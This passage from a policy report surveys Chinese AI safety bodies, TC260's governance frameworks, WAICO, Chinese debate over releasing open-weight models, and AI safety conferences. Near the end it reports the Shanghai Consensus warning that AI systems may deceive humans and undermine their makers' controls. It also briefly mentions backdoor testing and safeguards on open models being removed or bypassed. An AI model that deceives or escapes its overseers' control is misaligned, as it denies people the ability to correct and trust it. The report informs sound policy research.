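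She wrote that CnAISDA had been set up with government support but did not say whose. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, has since publicly confirmed this support, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which the three Carnegie authors published in AI Frontiers in October 2025. At that point CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website, and it used Tsinghua's address and telephone number.

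Its activity since then has been mostly meetings. At WAIC in July 2025, it hosted several panels with foreign experts on topics such as how countries might verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement. It also reissued, with small additions, voluntary safety commitments that Chinese companies first signed in December 2024.

A year later, on 18 July 2026, it organised a closed-door evening at WAIC on testing, standards and cooperation. More than 70 people came, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) summarises the programme. Yao described his Tsinghua team's progress on automated safety testing and named misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion" as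 dangers. A Tsinghua colleague spoke about safety benchmarks, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model", which is usually a scale for grading how well developed an organisation's practices are. The summary mentions no tests run by the association itself and does not specify whether any foreign AISI sent staff.

### The British and American institutes change their names

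Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, within days of the Paris summit. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or free speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The American change was part of a wider shift in policy. President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI within hours of taking office, and the institute's founding director resigned soon afterwards. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The shift also hurt the international network. The United States had promised it $11 million, including $3.8 million through the US Agency for International Development, which the administration had largely dismantled.

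*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao Xu, 2026), a report from a team at Fudan University, describes the two renamings as a single Western retreat from setting guardrails for AI to writing technical standards and managing the risks of competition between countries. This describes American rhetoric fairly but overstates the change in the institutes' work. Singer and colleagues note that CAISI kept many of its predecessor's core functions, and the British change narrowed that institute's focus to the severe risks that had prompted its creation.

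Still, the timing was awkward for CnAISDA, which was set up to talk to AISIs. It launched with "safety" in its English name and a founding document that mentioned existential risk, just as its two most important counterparts were dropping the word "safety".

### Testing, standards and diplomacy compared

The table compares CnAISDA with the British and American institutes on an AISI's three jobs.

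| Function | British institute | American institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and testing | Own staff test leading models and build testing software | Tests leading models | None of its own; several members test models separately |
| Standards | Research that can inform standards; founded without regulatory powers | Part of the government's standards agency | None of its own; people from member bodies sit on standards committees |
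| International cooperation | Helps run the *International AI Safety Report* | First chair of the international network | Its main purpose |

Judged by its own output, CnAISDA looks empty in the first two rows of the table, but Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, thinks this is the wrong way to judge it. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), published by the Asia Society, he argues that foreigners who kept asking where China's AISI was had overlooked a division of labour. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tools for testing models. Tsinghua and Zeng's institute in Beijing work out which risks to test for and how the results might fit into national and international rules. CAICT and TC260 handle standards. China has often governed strategic technologies through overlapping bodies like these, and Triolo sees the same pattern in semiconductors and biotechnology.

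He also points out that there is little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings affect a regulator's decision. For open-weight models, this weakness matters more than a missing budget line, because tests after release come too late to keep the weights private. The developer decides whether to publish, and no Chinese body is known to be responsible for first checking the model for severe risks.

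Testing methods have spread more easily than official ties have formed. When Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for frontier risks in 2025, it used Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observed that the Chinese work had moved closer to British and American practice in both the risks it covered and its methods.

China is doing plenty of work on standards, nearly all of it outside CnAISDA. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft plan covering 24 existing and future standards, including planned ones on loss of control, alignment and agents. A committee under the industry ministry published its own plan in March. It included standards on interpretability and risk classification, which the committee aimed to finish within two to three years. Concordia AI took the short timetable as a sign of commitment. TC260's more modest priorities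 for 2026 suggest that some of these plans were optimistic.

International cooperation should be CnAISDA's strength, but in March 2025, a month after the launch, the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with those named or transferring technology to them. They can still talk to BAAI, but it is hard to say where conversation about AI tests ends and technology transfer begins, so American researchers have reason to be careful. Other countries have more freedom to cooperate. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations in the past.

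### Why a network, and what is it for?

Singer and colleagues based their account on dozens of interviews and several hundred Chinese articles and Party documents. They describe CnAISDA as the achievement of a small group of well-connected people, above all Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng, who had worried about catastrophic risk for years. The creation of the British and American institutes gave this group an opening, because China now needed someone to send to the meetings. Making CnAISDA a network suited everyone involved. The government did not have to choose among several rival institutions, each with powerful friends, while the members kept their independence and gained standing abroad, and developers faced no new requirements.

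According to the paper, the association is limited by its vague relationship to the government, its few resources, and Chinese leaders' greater concern for economic growth than for frontier safety. American interest in cooperation had also collapsed. Even so, the paper predicts that the association will matter through its members, whose experts now have a stronger claim to officials' attention.

A more sceptical reading is that CnAISDA exists mainly for diplomacy. China wanted to join meetings from which it had been absent, and a coalition with an English website was the easiest way to do so. The Carnegie paper concedes much of this. It suggests that the government backed the association largely because it wanted to take part in global discussions, and an AI Frontiers article by the same writers called the association "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

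Evidence from 2026 also supports the sceptics. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference as Triolo and wrote for the same Asia Society collection, was much less positive. His contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice still meant security and control of information. Developers treated it as a compliance issue, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Triolo was describing the safety institutes and Graylin the regulators and developers. They disagree mainly about how much the institutes influence regulators and developers.

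So far the evidence of such influence is weak. In April 2025 the Party's Politburo called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response" for AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest that the CnAISDA group may have helped shape the leadership's thinking. But the leadership first prominently called for AI safety oversight seven months before the association was launched, so CnAISDA may be a result of official concern rather than a cause. TC260's new AI safety working group is better evidence, since two of its five leaders, Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai, are also among CnAISDA's listed experts. This is the kind of route to influence described in the Carnegie paper, though both men already held senior posts elsewhere and might well have been chosen anyway.

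On balance, the diplomatic reading describes CnAISDA itself better, since it has published no tests and imposed no requirements on developers. The Carnegie reading better describes its members, who do test models and draft standards, though most were already doing so before CnAISDA existed.

### Chinese scientists in international reports

Chinese experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* before China had an AISI to represent it. The governments at Bletchley commissioned the report, and its first edition came out in January 2025, a few weeks before CnAISDA's launch. Zeng sat on the report's expert advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write it.

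China's role continued in the second edition, published in February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues list China, but not the United States, among the countries and organisations with nominees on the panel. The panel gives technical feedback and does not endorse policies, so its members' approval does not commit any government. Yao and Zhang were senior advisers, and Ng was again among the writers, the only one listed from a Chinese organisation. The industry reviewers include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta but no Chinese developer, although the report has a section on open-weight models.

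The United Nations created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Their three-year term began on 12 February 2026, and China, Germany and the United States have two members each, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* (2026).

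*Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* (Li, 2026) names the Chinese members as Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Neither belongs to the group that built CnAISDA. The panel's subject is also broader than safety, covering the opportunities of AI as well as the risks. Its preliminary findings were on the agenda when UN members held their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026.

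### A treaty organisation in Shanghai

By then China was also building its own international organisation. At WAIC in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang had announced support for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. Guterres attended the ceremony. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) calls WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that it is outside the UN system.

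The first signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia, but no major Western democracy. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to a notice from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026). By November there were 38 founding members. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first to do so, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026).

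The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who went through the text article by article, thinks this low number will let WAICO start early but could make it look absurd. Decisions require a quorum of two-thirds of the members, so if there were only three members, two countries would be enough for a meeting. If consensus fails, decisions also require a two-thirds majority of those voting. The organisation will have a council and a secretariat. Member states will fund it, but it may also accept money from companies and individuals if the council agrees and the gift does not distort its work.

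WAICO does a different job from the AISIs, though it is sometimes mentioned alongside them. An AISI employs or coordinates people who examine models. WAICO is an organization of governments, and its listed functions are to match supply with demand among members, build skills, coordinate rules and technical standards, and support research. Addressing AI risks is one of its four stated purposes. In November the foreign ministry emphasized practical cooperation with developing countries, and Xi has promised them 5,000 training places over five years. A country can take part in both groups, as Kenya has by co-founding the AISI network and signing the WAICO agreement.

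Graylin describes two views of WAICO. It may be China's attempt to set standards and tie developing countries to its technology before the United Nations agrees on anything binding. Or it may complement the UN, whose own plans for training and affordable computing are very similar. Graylin thinks the first view is right about China's intentions and the second about what WAICO will do. In *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* (He, 2026), Alex He, a specialist in Chinese digital policy, leans towards the first view and expects WAICO to become a coalition centred on China that spreads Chinese open models and infrastructure abroad.

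The agreement gives some support to that expectation, since one of the functions it lists is to encourage joint work on an "open-source ecosystem". But he notes that neither Xi's speech at the conference nor the announcement of WAICO explicitly committed China to keeping its models open. The functions that Magliveras sets out do not include testing a model before members share it.

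## What do Chinese institutions and the government say about open release?

By August 2026, China still had no law that classified models by risk before their weights were released. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, found only early signs of one in proposals by legal scholars, commentary in state media, and talks between officials and a few companies. Developers have to infer what the state and its experts expect of them from research reports, voluntary frameworks and speeches. Most of these favour open release, often for reasons that have little to do with safety.

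### Research reports, 2024 and 2025

Concordia AI published *Responsible Open Sourcing of Foundation Models* in April 2024, nine months before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese open models famous. The report covers the large general-purpose models on which other developers build products. As the title suggests, Concordia wanted open release to continue, but with conditions. Its chief executive later helped write the November 2026 framework on open-weight models.

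After R1 came out, the discussion turned to industrial strategy. Zheng Xiaolong and Li Jiatong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences compared open and closed development in the Academy's journal (*Discussion on Open-Source and Closed-Source Technology Models in Era of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). They found that both have strengths and shortcomings in how they affect innovation and the community of developers and companies around a model. Zheng was more enthusiastic about openness that June in a magazine article that Cheung and Wang quote. He described a Chinese path on which openness secures the country's technological independence and brings in developers from around the world.

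The Shanghai Jiao Tong University report of July 2025 covers even more, because its definition of open source, given earlier, is not limited to models. Someone could support open source in this sense and hold almost any view on releasing model weights. For example, a government could pay for shared datasets and programming tools and still forbid the release of a dangerous model.

Wang Zhe and Xue Lan, also writing in 2025, describe open-source models as an "innovation commons". A commons is a resource that many people share, such as a village pasture. The comparison suits open models because each user can add improvements that benefit the others. It works less well for misuse, because villagers can fine or exclude a neighbour who overgrazes the pasture, but nobody can do this to a stranger who has copied a model's weights. Xue evidently favours openness despite knowing the dangers of AI,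 since he also co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks.

### CAICT on misuse

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, is more worried about how people use open models. Its *AI Safety Governance Research Report* (2025 edition), published in January 2026, says open release makes AI much easier to obtain and use, and warns that it makes abuse easier too. CAICT does not blame the developers. It argues that the harm arises along a complicated chain of people who adapt, package and deploy a model, so simple "back-end" protections fit open models poorly. A provider's filters and account bans are examples of such protections.

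CAICT's examples are less alarming than the argument. A slide version of the report, which Jeffrey Ding discusses in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, mentions KawaiiGPT, a black-market chatbot that spread on the code-sharing site GitHub in September 2025 and that users could install in under five minutes. Ding also cites an outside analysis, which found that KawaiiGPT and a similar tool gave low-level hackers some help but were technically underwhelming. The case shows how quickly a finished tool can spread through an open-source community, but not what someone can do with the weights of a strong model.

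The full report also gives the example of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. When people used it to run DeepSeek privately, it opened a network port by default and required no password, so an intruder could reach the model, steal sensitive material or feed it false information. Here the victim is the person who downloaded the model. The flaw was in Ollama rather than the model's weights, and its developers could fix it with an ordinary update.

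CAICT also says that a company building a product on somebody else's model usually doesn't know what data went into the model or how its developer trained it. The company can add guardrails or connect the model to a reliable store of facts, but it can't remove a fault already in the model. According to CAICT, this applies both to open models and to models obtained through commercial partnerships.

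CAICT still does not recommend fewer open releases. It advises organisations in finance, medicine and education to prefer running AI on their own premises, which they can do only if they have the weights. It also advises them to test the configuration, any added data and the guardrails before launch. For developers, its most relevant advice on open release is to clean the training data, because the effects remain in the released weights. But CAICT mainly wants violence, discrimination and sensitive information removed, whereas the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues described earlier made a model resistant to tampering by removing biological texts that most reviewers would find unobjectionable.

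In July 2025 CAICT and partners also launched an Open-Source Safety Initiative. It appeared alongside a broader industry pledge, the AI Safety Commitments, which CAICT had drafted through the industry alliance it leads. Twenty-two companies had signed the pledge by the time of the governance report, and 18 of them published examples of their practice that July under six headings: risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and frontier research. None of these headings is specific to open release, so the separate initiative filled a gap, but both it and the pledge were voluntary.

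### What TC260's frameworks ask

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has paid more attention to open models with each revision of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the 2024 version as more of a "declaration" of goals and principles. According to the article, a revision became necessary partly because small open-source models had made it easier to enter the field.

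TC260 released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists its main changes as a finer classification of risks and a set of principles for grading them. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) say the framework shows growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

Grading risk is sensible but awkward to apply to open models. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the grade depends on where people use a system, how widely they use it and how capable it is. A company that runs a chatbot for hospitals knows all three, but a developer about to publish weights knows only how capable the model is, and even that may change once others train it further. If the developer assumed the worst plausible use, almost every strong model would get a high grade.

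Framework 3.0 appeared on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. According to Xinhua (新华网), in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration guided the work, and the drafters included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the regulator's data and technology centre. The framework directly compares the safeguards of open and closed models under the heading of unreliable safety mechanisms.

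| | Weaknesses that TC260 lists |
|---|---|
| Closed models | The company alone designs the safeguards. The rules are opaque, outsiders struggle to audit them, users cannot adjust them, and the safeguards judge context poorly. |
| Open models | Other people can remove, weaken or get round the safeguards. Nobody can update or repair every copy. |

TC260 doesn't rank these weaknesses. The criticism of closed models is fair, and Hugging Face's trouble with commercial models, described earlier, is an example of the last weakness. But a regulator can order a company to explain its rules or let auditors in, and it has no similar remedy for the weaknesses of open models.

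The framework also has instructions for people who download open models. In a television interview reposted by the news site 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a presenter from the state broadcaster CCTV said that version 3.0 strengthens the security of the open-source ecosystem and specifies prohibited acts in downloading and using open models. This at least puts responsibility on the person who tampers with a model. But the framework is guidance and carries no penalties. The presenter's guest, the law professor Wen Yuheng, thought companies would follow it anyway, because regulators can judge them against it and customers will trust a company that complies. Those incentives apply to Chinese companies that need to protect their reputation, but not to anonymous users abroad.

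Wang Zhiwei works at the regulator's data and technology centre, which helped draft the AI Safety Governance Framework. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang told CCTV News (央视新闻) that China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, guardrail strength, and backdoors in open-source components. A backdoor is a hidden way into a program, or a hidden trigger that changes how it behaves.

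Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that for the testing, companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should make spot checks. For an open model, the third party would have to finish verifying the results before the upload. Under the framework, companies should also build safety into each stage of a product's life, including its withdrawal, but open-weight models have no withdrawal stage.

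### Does openness itself make models safer?

Some Chinese advocates argue that openness itself improves safety, not just that its benefits outweigh its risks. They include Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, and Wang and Xue. The claim has a precedent in open-source software. When anyone can read a program's code, more people look for flaws, and a programmer who finds one can write a fix for everyone to install. Much of the internet runs on software maintained this way.

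Models are less like software than the phrase "open source" implies. A programmer can often find the line of code that causes a fault. CAICT says this is very hard with a large model because hundreds of billions of parameters act together, and nobody can reliably trace how much any of them contributed to an answer. Outsiders can still find faults by testing an open model and studying its internals, which is the strongest part of the case for openness.

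The comparison with software does not hold for repairs. When a developer publishes corrected weights, anyone who built on the old ones must repeat their changes and test the result. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to a count cited by Cheung and Wang, and many of them may have inherited flaws from the models they were built on.

Deliberate misuse is an even harder problem. Outside scrutiny helps people who want a model to be safe, but it doesn't stop others from misusing it, and may even help them if researchers publish how they bypassed its safeguards. Defenders can use the same weights, which might give them an advantage in cybersecurity. It is much less obvious how an open model would help a hospital defend itself against a new pathogen as quickly as it might help someone make one.

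The claim seems right that openness helps people find faults, but wrong that it helps correct them in copies already in use. Whether openness makes a model safer overall depends on how much harm the model could do. If it could do little, letting people examine it has almost no downside. The more a model could help an attacker, the less the benefit of letting users inspect it makes up for the developer being unable to recall it.

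Chinese scholars also argue for open release on grounds of *anquan*, a word that covers both safety and security. At a meeting convened in May 2026 by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property tribunal, Gu Lingyun of Peking University described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty. An organisation that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the system, and may lose access whenever the provider chooses. A domestic closed model solves only the first two problems. A ministry, a bank or the army can run an open-weight model offline and train it on secret data.

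This is a good reason for Chinese institutions to possess weights, but a developer could license them privately to a ministry or a bank without releasing them to everybody. The case for worldwide release depends on what China gains abroad. Zhang Huibin, a law professor, and Xu Lei argued in June 2026 that countries that adopt Chinese open models will naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. They may be right about the standards, since changing tools is expensive. The norms are easier to reject, because a user who dislikes a model's behaviour can train it to behave differently.

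### What Xi endorsed in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The Wall Street Journal and others took this as an endorsement of open-source AI models, but The Strategist disputes that reading. The Chinese slogan is older than today's language models and covers far more than model weights.

In the rest of the speech, Xi offered four views on international AI development, according to Webster (2026) in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. One called for openness, shared benefit and innovation, and the next called on countries to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Xi ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. In Chinese politics, loss of control can refer to the state losing control of technology as well as to people losing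 the ability to stop a machine, but Webster thinks it would also include the disasters that safety researchers fear.

Pairing openness with control follows an old formula. Xi said in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and China's rules on generative AI require equal emphasis on both. Webster concludes that the government has embraced open models but hasn't yet decided how to balance them against security. Webster's reading is more convincing than the newspapers' because it accounts for the whole speech. The speech is therefore a poor guide to any particular decision, since an official could quote it to support either publishing a model or withholding it.

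The standards committee, TC260, adopted language from the speech in the preface to Framework 3.0, published two months later. The preface's guiding principle is to strengthen risk awareness and ensure security and controllability, which matches Xi's second view almost word for word. The framework also keeps the other half of the formula, as its section on principles still calls promoting AI innovation the first priority.

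Xi also criticised the "overextension of the concept of national security", DW reported, in an apparent reference to American controls on technology. Praising openness helps China contrast itself with the United States, which restricts access to chips. He regards China's commitment to open AI as real but dependent on conditions that may not last. Rivalry with the United States now helps sustain that commitment.

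### Why the releases have continued

The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing model weights. Webster infers that officials did not consider the spread of recent models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He offers several explanations, based partly on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts.

Open release benefits China in ways that don't depend on whether it makes models safer. China has much less computing power than the United States. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only five per cent as much. Publishing weights lets people elsewhere run and improve Chinese models on their own machines, and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to them. It also helps with trust. An executive at Z.ai said that American customers "just don't accept your API" when a company is Chinese,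 so it has to offer the weights.

Webster doubts that the Communist Party would crack down out of fear of dissidents with uncensored models, a fear that foreign observers often expect it to have. A dissident with such a model still has to reach an audience through Chinese platforms, which verify users' identities and monitor their posts. Running the most capable models at full capacity can also require millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

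He takes the cyber risk more seriously. American and British government testers rated the best Chinese models well behind the best American ones at offensive hacking, but also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to hack. Webster adds that a dangerous attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model. China's most capable adversaries may gain little from one more open release because they can already attack China in other ways.

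A senior engineer at Z.ai made a similar case to Cheung and Wang in July. He said that most people lack the computing power to use China's largest models on a scale that would threaten the country's security, and that the United States, the only actor that has it, already has better models. This marginal-risk argument covers only threats to China. A criminal group that attacks hospitals outside China needs far less computing power than a state does, and can rent it.

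Officials may also be counting on having time to respond. People in Silicon Valley usually estimate that the leading Chinese models are about six months behind the American ones. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if advanced AI produces some unexpected danger, the Americans will probably encounter it first, and China can then block its own next release. This is a reasonable way to avoid new mistakes if the Americans notice the danger and make it public. It doesn't protect against a danger that emerges later in a model already published, for instance because someone has found a better way to train or use it. Six months would also be a short time to design a system of controls from nothing.

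### Proposals for limits

Several Chinese lawyers want that system in place beforehand. At the court's meeting in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control:

- Developers of basic and general-purpose open-source technology would register it with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or its owners could open it only in a limited way under strict control.

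Huang Li, whose research was supported by a major national social science project, proposes adding a "negative list" of models that developers may not publish. The list would cover models whose weights someone could use to work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

Chen's levels and Huang's list would restrict different models. Chen's levels depend on how important a technology is to the state, so a highly capable but harmless model could face the strictest control, while a weaker model with dangerous knowledge of virology could need only registration. Huang's list is based on the harm a model could do, which is closer to how safety researchers think about frontier risks. Its weakness is that it sets no threshold for how well a model can help find software vulnerabilities. Programmers look for these every day in order to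 fix them, and almost any good coding model can help, so the ban would cover most of the models that China now publishes.

The government's discussions seem closer to Chen's concerns. Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) to discuss limits on the most advanced models, and Beijing was reportedly considering restrictions on foreign access to them. Officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Ten days later, in Shanghai, Xi criticised other countries for stretching the concept of national security.

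A company can refuse foreign customers for an app or an API and still serve Chinese ones, but it can't do that with weights on a public website. A limit on foreign access would therefore in practice end the open release of any model it covered. People in China would lose access to the weights too, unless developers supplied them privately. Such a limit might well reduce the risk of misuse abroad, but only as a side effect of protecting Chinese technology from competitors. ByteDance's presence at the talks also suggests that the aim is to protect technology, since the company keeps its main Doubao models closed.

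The talks had not stopped releases by the end of the summer. Moonshot AI, which was not among the three companies named, published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, a day early, and Alibaba resumed open releases of its largest models. Also on 27 July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by CCTV, explained the logic of tiered control to a general audience. Cheung and Wang take this as a sign that Beijing is converging on such a system. Their evidence shows only that scholars have proposed tiers, that a state media account takes the idea seriously, and that one ministry has discussed limits, perhaps for other reasons. DeepSeek has drawn up three risk tiers for its own releases, as Cheng Qian (程茜) reported in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026).

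## What do conferences contribute?

Chinese safety bodies use conferences to publish their work and to meet foreign researchers and officials. The largest is the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai every July. In 2026 it drew 1,568 Chinese and foreign experts, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Because so many experts are in one city, organisations hold their own forums and private workshops around the main programme. Most of these meetings produce only speeches, but a few have led to company pledges, published tests or signed statements. Two workshops contributed to the November 2026 framework for open-weight models.

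### A pledge and a set of tests at WAIC 2025

In July 2025, WAIC devoted one of its main sessions to AI safety for the first time. CnAISDA, the network of Chinese safety institutions, organised the three-hour plenary, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes in detail. Yu Xiaohui, who heads the industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, warned in a speech there that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Four months later, CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety that did not discuss these weapons, which *AI Safety in China #24* calls surprising after Yu's remarks. This suggests that a speech by the head of an institution is a poor guide to what its staff will work on next.

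The plenary's most concrete result was a revised version of the voluntary safety commitments that CAICT had drafted for Chinese companies. The first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth, which had promised research on frontier safety, now also covers preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings. But the new wording does not define those risks, and it drops the original references to agents and embodied AI, such as robots. The revision also adds a seventh commitment, to take part in international discussions of AI safety.

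Five companies joined the original 17 signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms manufacturer ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of the five is a leading developer of open-weight models. CAICT also launched a website listing 43 ways signatories carry out the commitments, but Concordia AI found the descriptions too general to show what any one company does. The pledge at least commits named companies to specific promises, though none of those promises concerns the release of weights.

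Shanghai AI Laboratory helped run another main session, on scientific frontiers. There, Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, announced a risk framework written with Concordia AI and a technical report on tests of 18 large models against the framework's red and yellow lines. At WAIC the year before, Zhou had only proposed the idea of such lines. The conference probably had little influence on the tests themselves, but it gave the laboratory a deadline and an audience for the results.

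Concordia AI released its yearly survey of Chinese AI safety at the same WAIC and hosted its own AI Safety and Governance Forum. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on safety and governance among the more than 100 smaller forums that year. This was only one more than in 2024, but the subject had moved into the main programme.

WAIC also issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which briefly addressed open models. It called for an "open source compliance system" and "technical safety guidelines for open source communities". Concordia AI points out that the plan came from the conference rather than directly from the central government, and that no agency had been publicly assigned to carry it out.

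### Statements that scientists sign

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are much smaller than WAIC, and participants aim to sign a joint statement at the end of each one. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started the series in October 2023. The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before WAIC opened.

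Conference participants signed the "Shanghai Consensus", which warned of growing evidence that future AI systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". They asked developers of the most capable models to provide assurance that their models are safe. They also called for verifiable global red lines on AI behavior and more research on systems that are safe by design. The signatories wrote that some existing systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' controls, whereas earlier statements in the series had mostly treated such dangers as future ones.

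The Chinese signatories included Yao, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Fu Ying, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, also signed, and he met Shanghai's Party secretary and science ministry officials around the time of the conference. The official summaries of those meetings mention safety but not which risks were discussed.

None of the main requests in the Shanghai Consensus concerned publishing model weights. The fifth dialogue, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, addressed the subject directly. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, which Zhang founded, published the full statement in Chinese and English in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (Tsinghua AIR, 2026). The signatories predicted that within a year, people with very few resources could carry out some cyberattacks that previously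 required a state.

They made a different recommendation on open weights for each of two dangers:

- **Cyberattacks.** Governments and developers should agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. A legal agreement should back these thresholds, because voluntary promises are not enough. The signatories considered delay especially important for open-weight models, since nobody can reverse their release.
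- **Biological misuse.** Developers should filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the data before they train an open-weight model. The signatories did not expect filtering to work indefinitely on its own, but thought it could slow the spread of dangerous abilities while researchers develop stronger safeguards.

In another, stricter passage, the signatories say that only vetted users, such as researchers at approved institutions, should have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities until society has better defences. Taken literally, this would rule out releasing the weights of a model with these capabilities unless filtering had first removed the capabilities. The signatories do not say so explicitly, perhaps because some participants would have refused to sign a call for closed models.

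The London text is the more useful of the two for a developer deciding whether to publish weights, because it describes what to do before release. It is still a statement by individuals. Yao and Xue have access to Chinese officials, but neither can delay a release, and the legal agreement the signatories want does not exist.

### A proposal from Beijing and a research agenda from Singapore

The World Internet Conference is closer to the Chinese state than the dialogues are, as China's internet regulator organises the annual meeting. In July 2022, the body behind it became an international organisation based in Beijing (World Internet Conference, 2026). At the November 2025 meeting, an expert group published a proposal for managing severe AI risks through the United Nations. Yi Zeng led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and about 40 experts contributed.

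Zeng and colleagues observed that only a few countries take part in cross-border tests of the most capable models. They called for a wider arrangement in which countries would share testing tools and platforms, warn each other of dangers, and jointly restrict the use of AI in work on missiles and weapons of mass destruction. In an emergency, countries could suspend risky experiments or stop the deployment of a model. These emergency powers suit hosted models much better than open ones, because nobody can recall an open model after its release.

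*AI Safety in China #24* says the proposal may influence the internet regulator because the conference is so close to it. That may be right, but the official summaries of the opening and main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss AI safety, so at that meeting AI safety was still a topic for experts rather than political leaders.

The Singapore Consensus, which grew out of a 2025 conference in Singapore, is a list of research priorities rather than a plan for governments. Before it was revised, Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub invited people to a workshop to discuss which priorities remained urgent and what was missing (*Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*). By helping to run the workshop, which Singapore's media and technology regulator supported, Concordia AI helped organise the revision as well as commenting on it.

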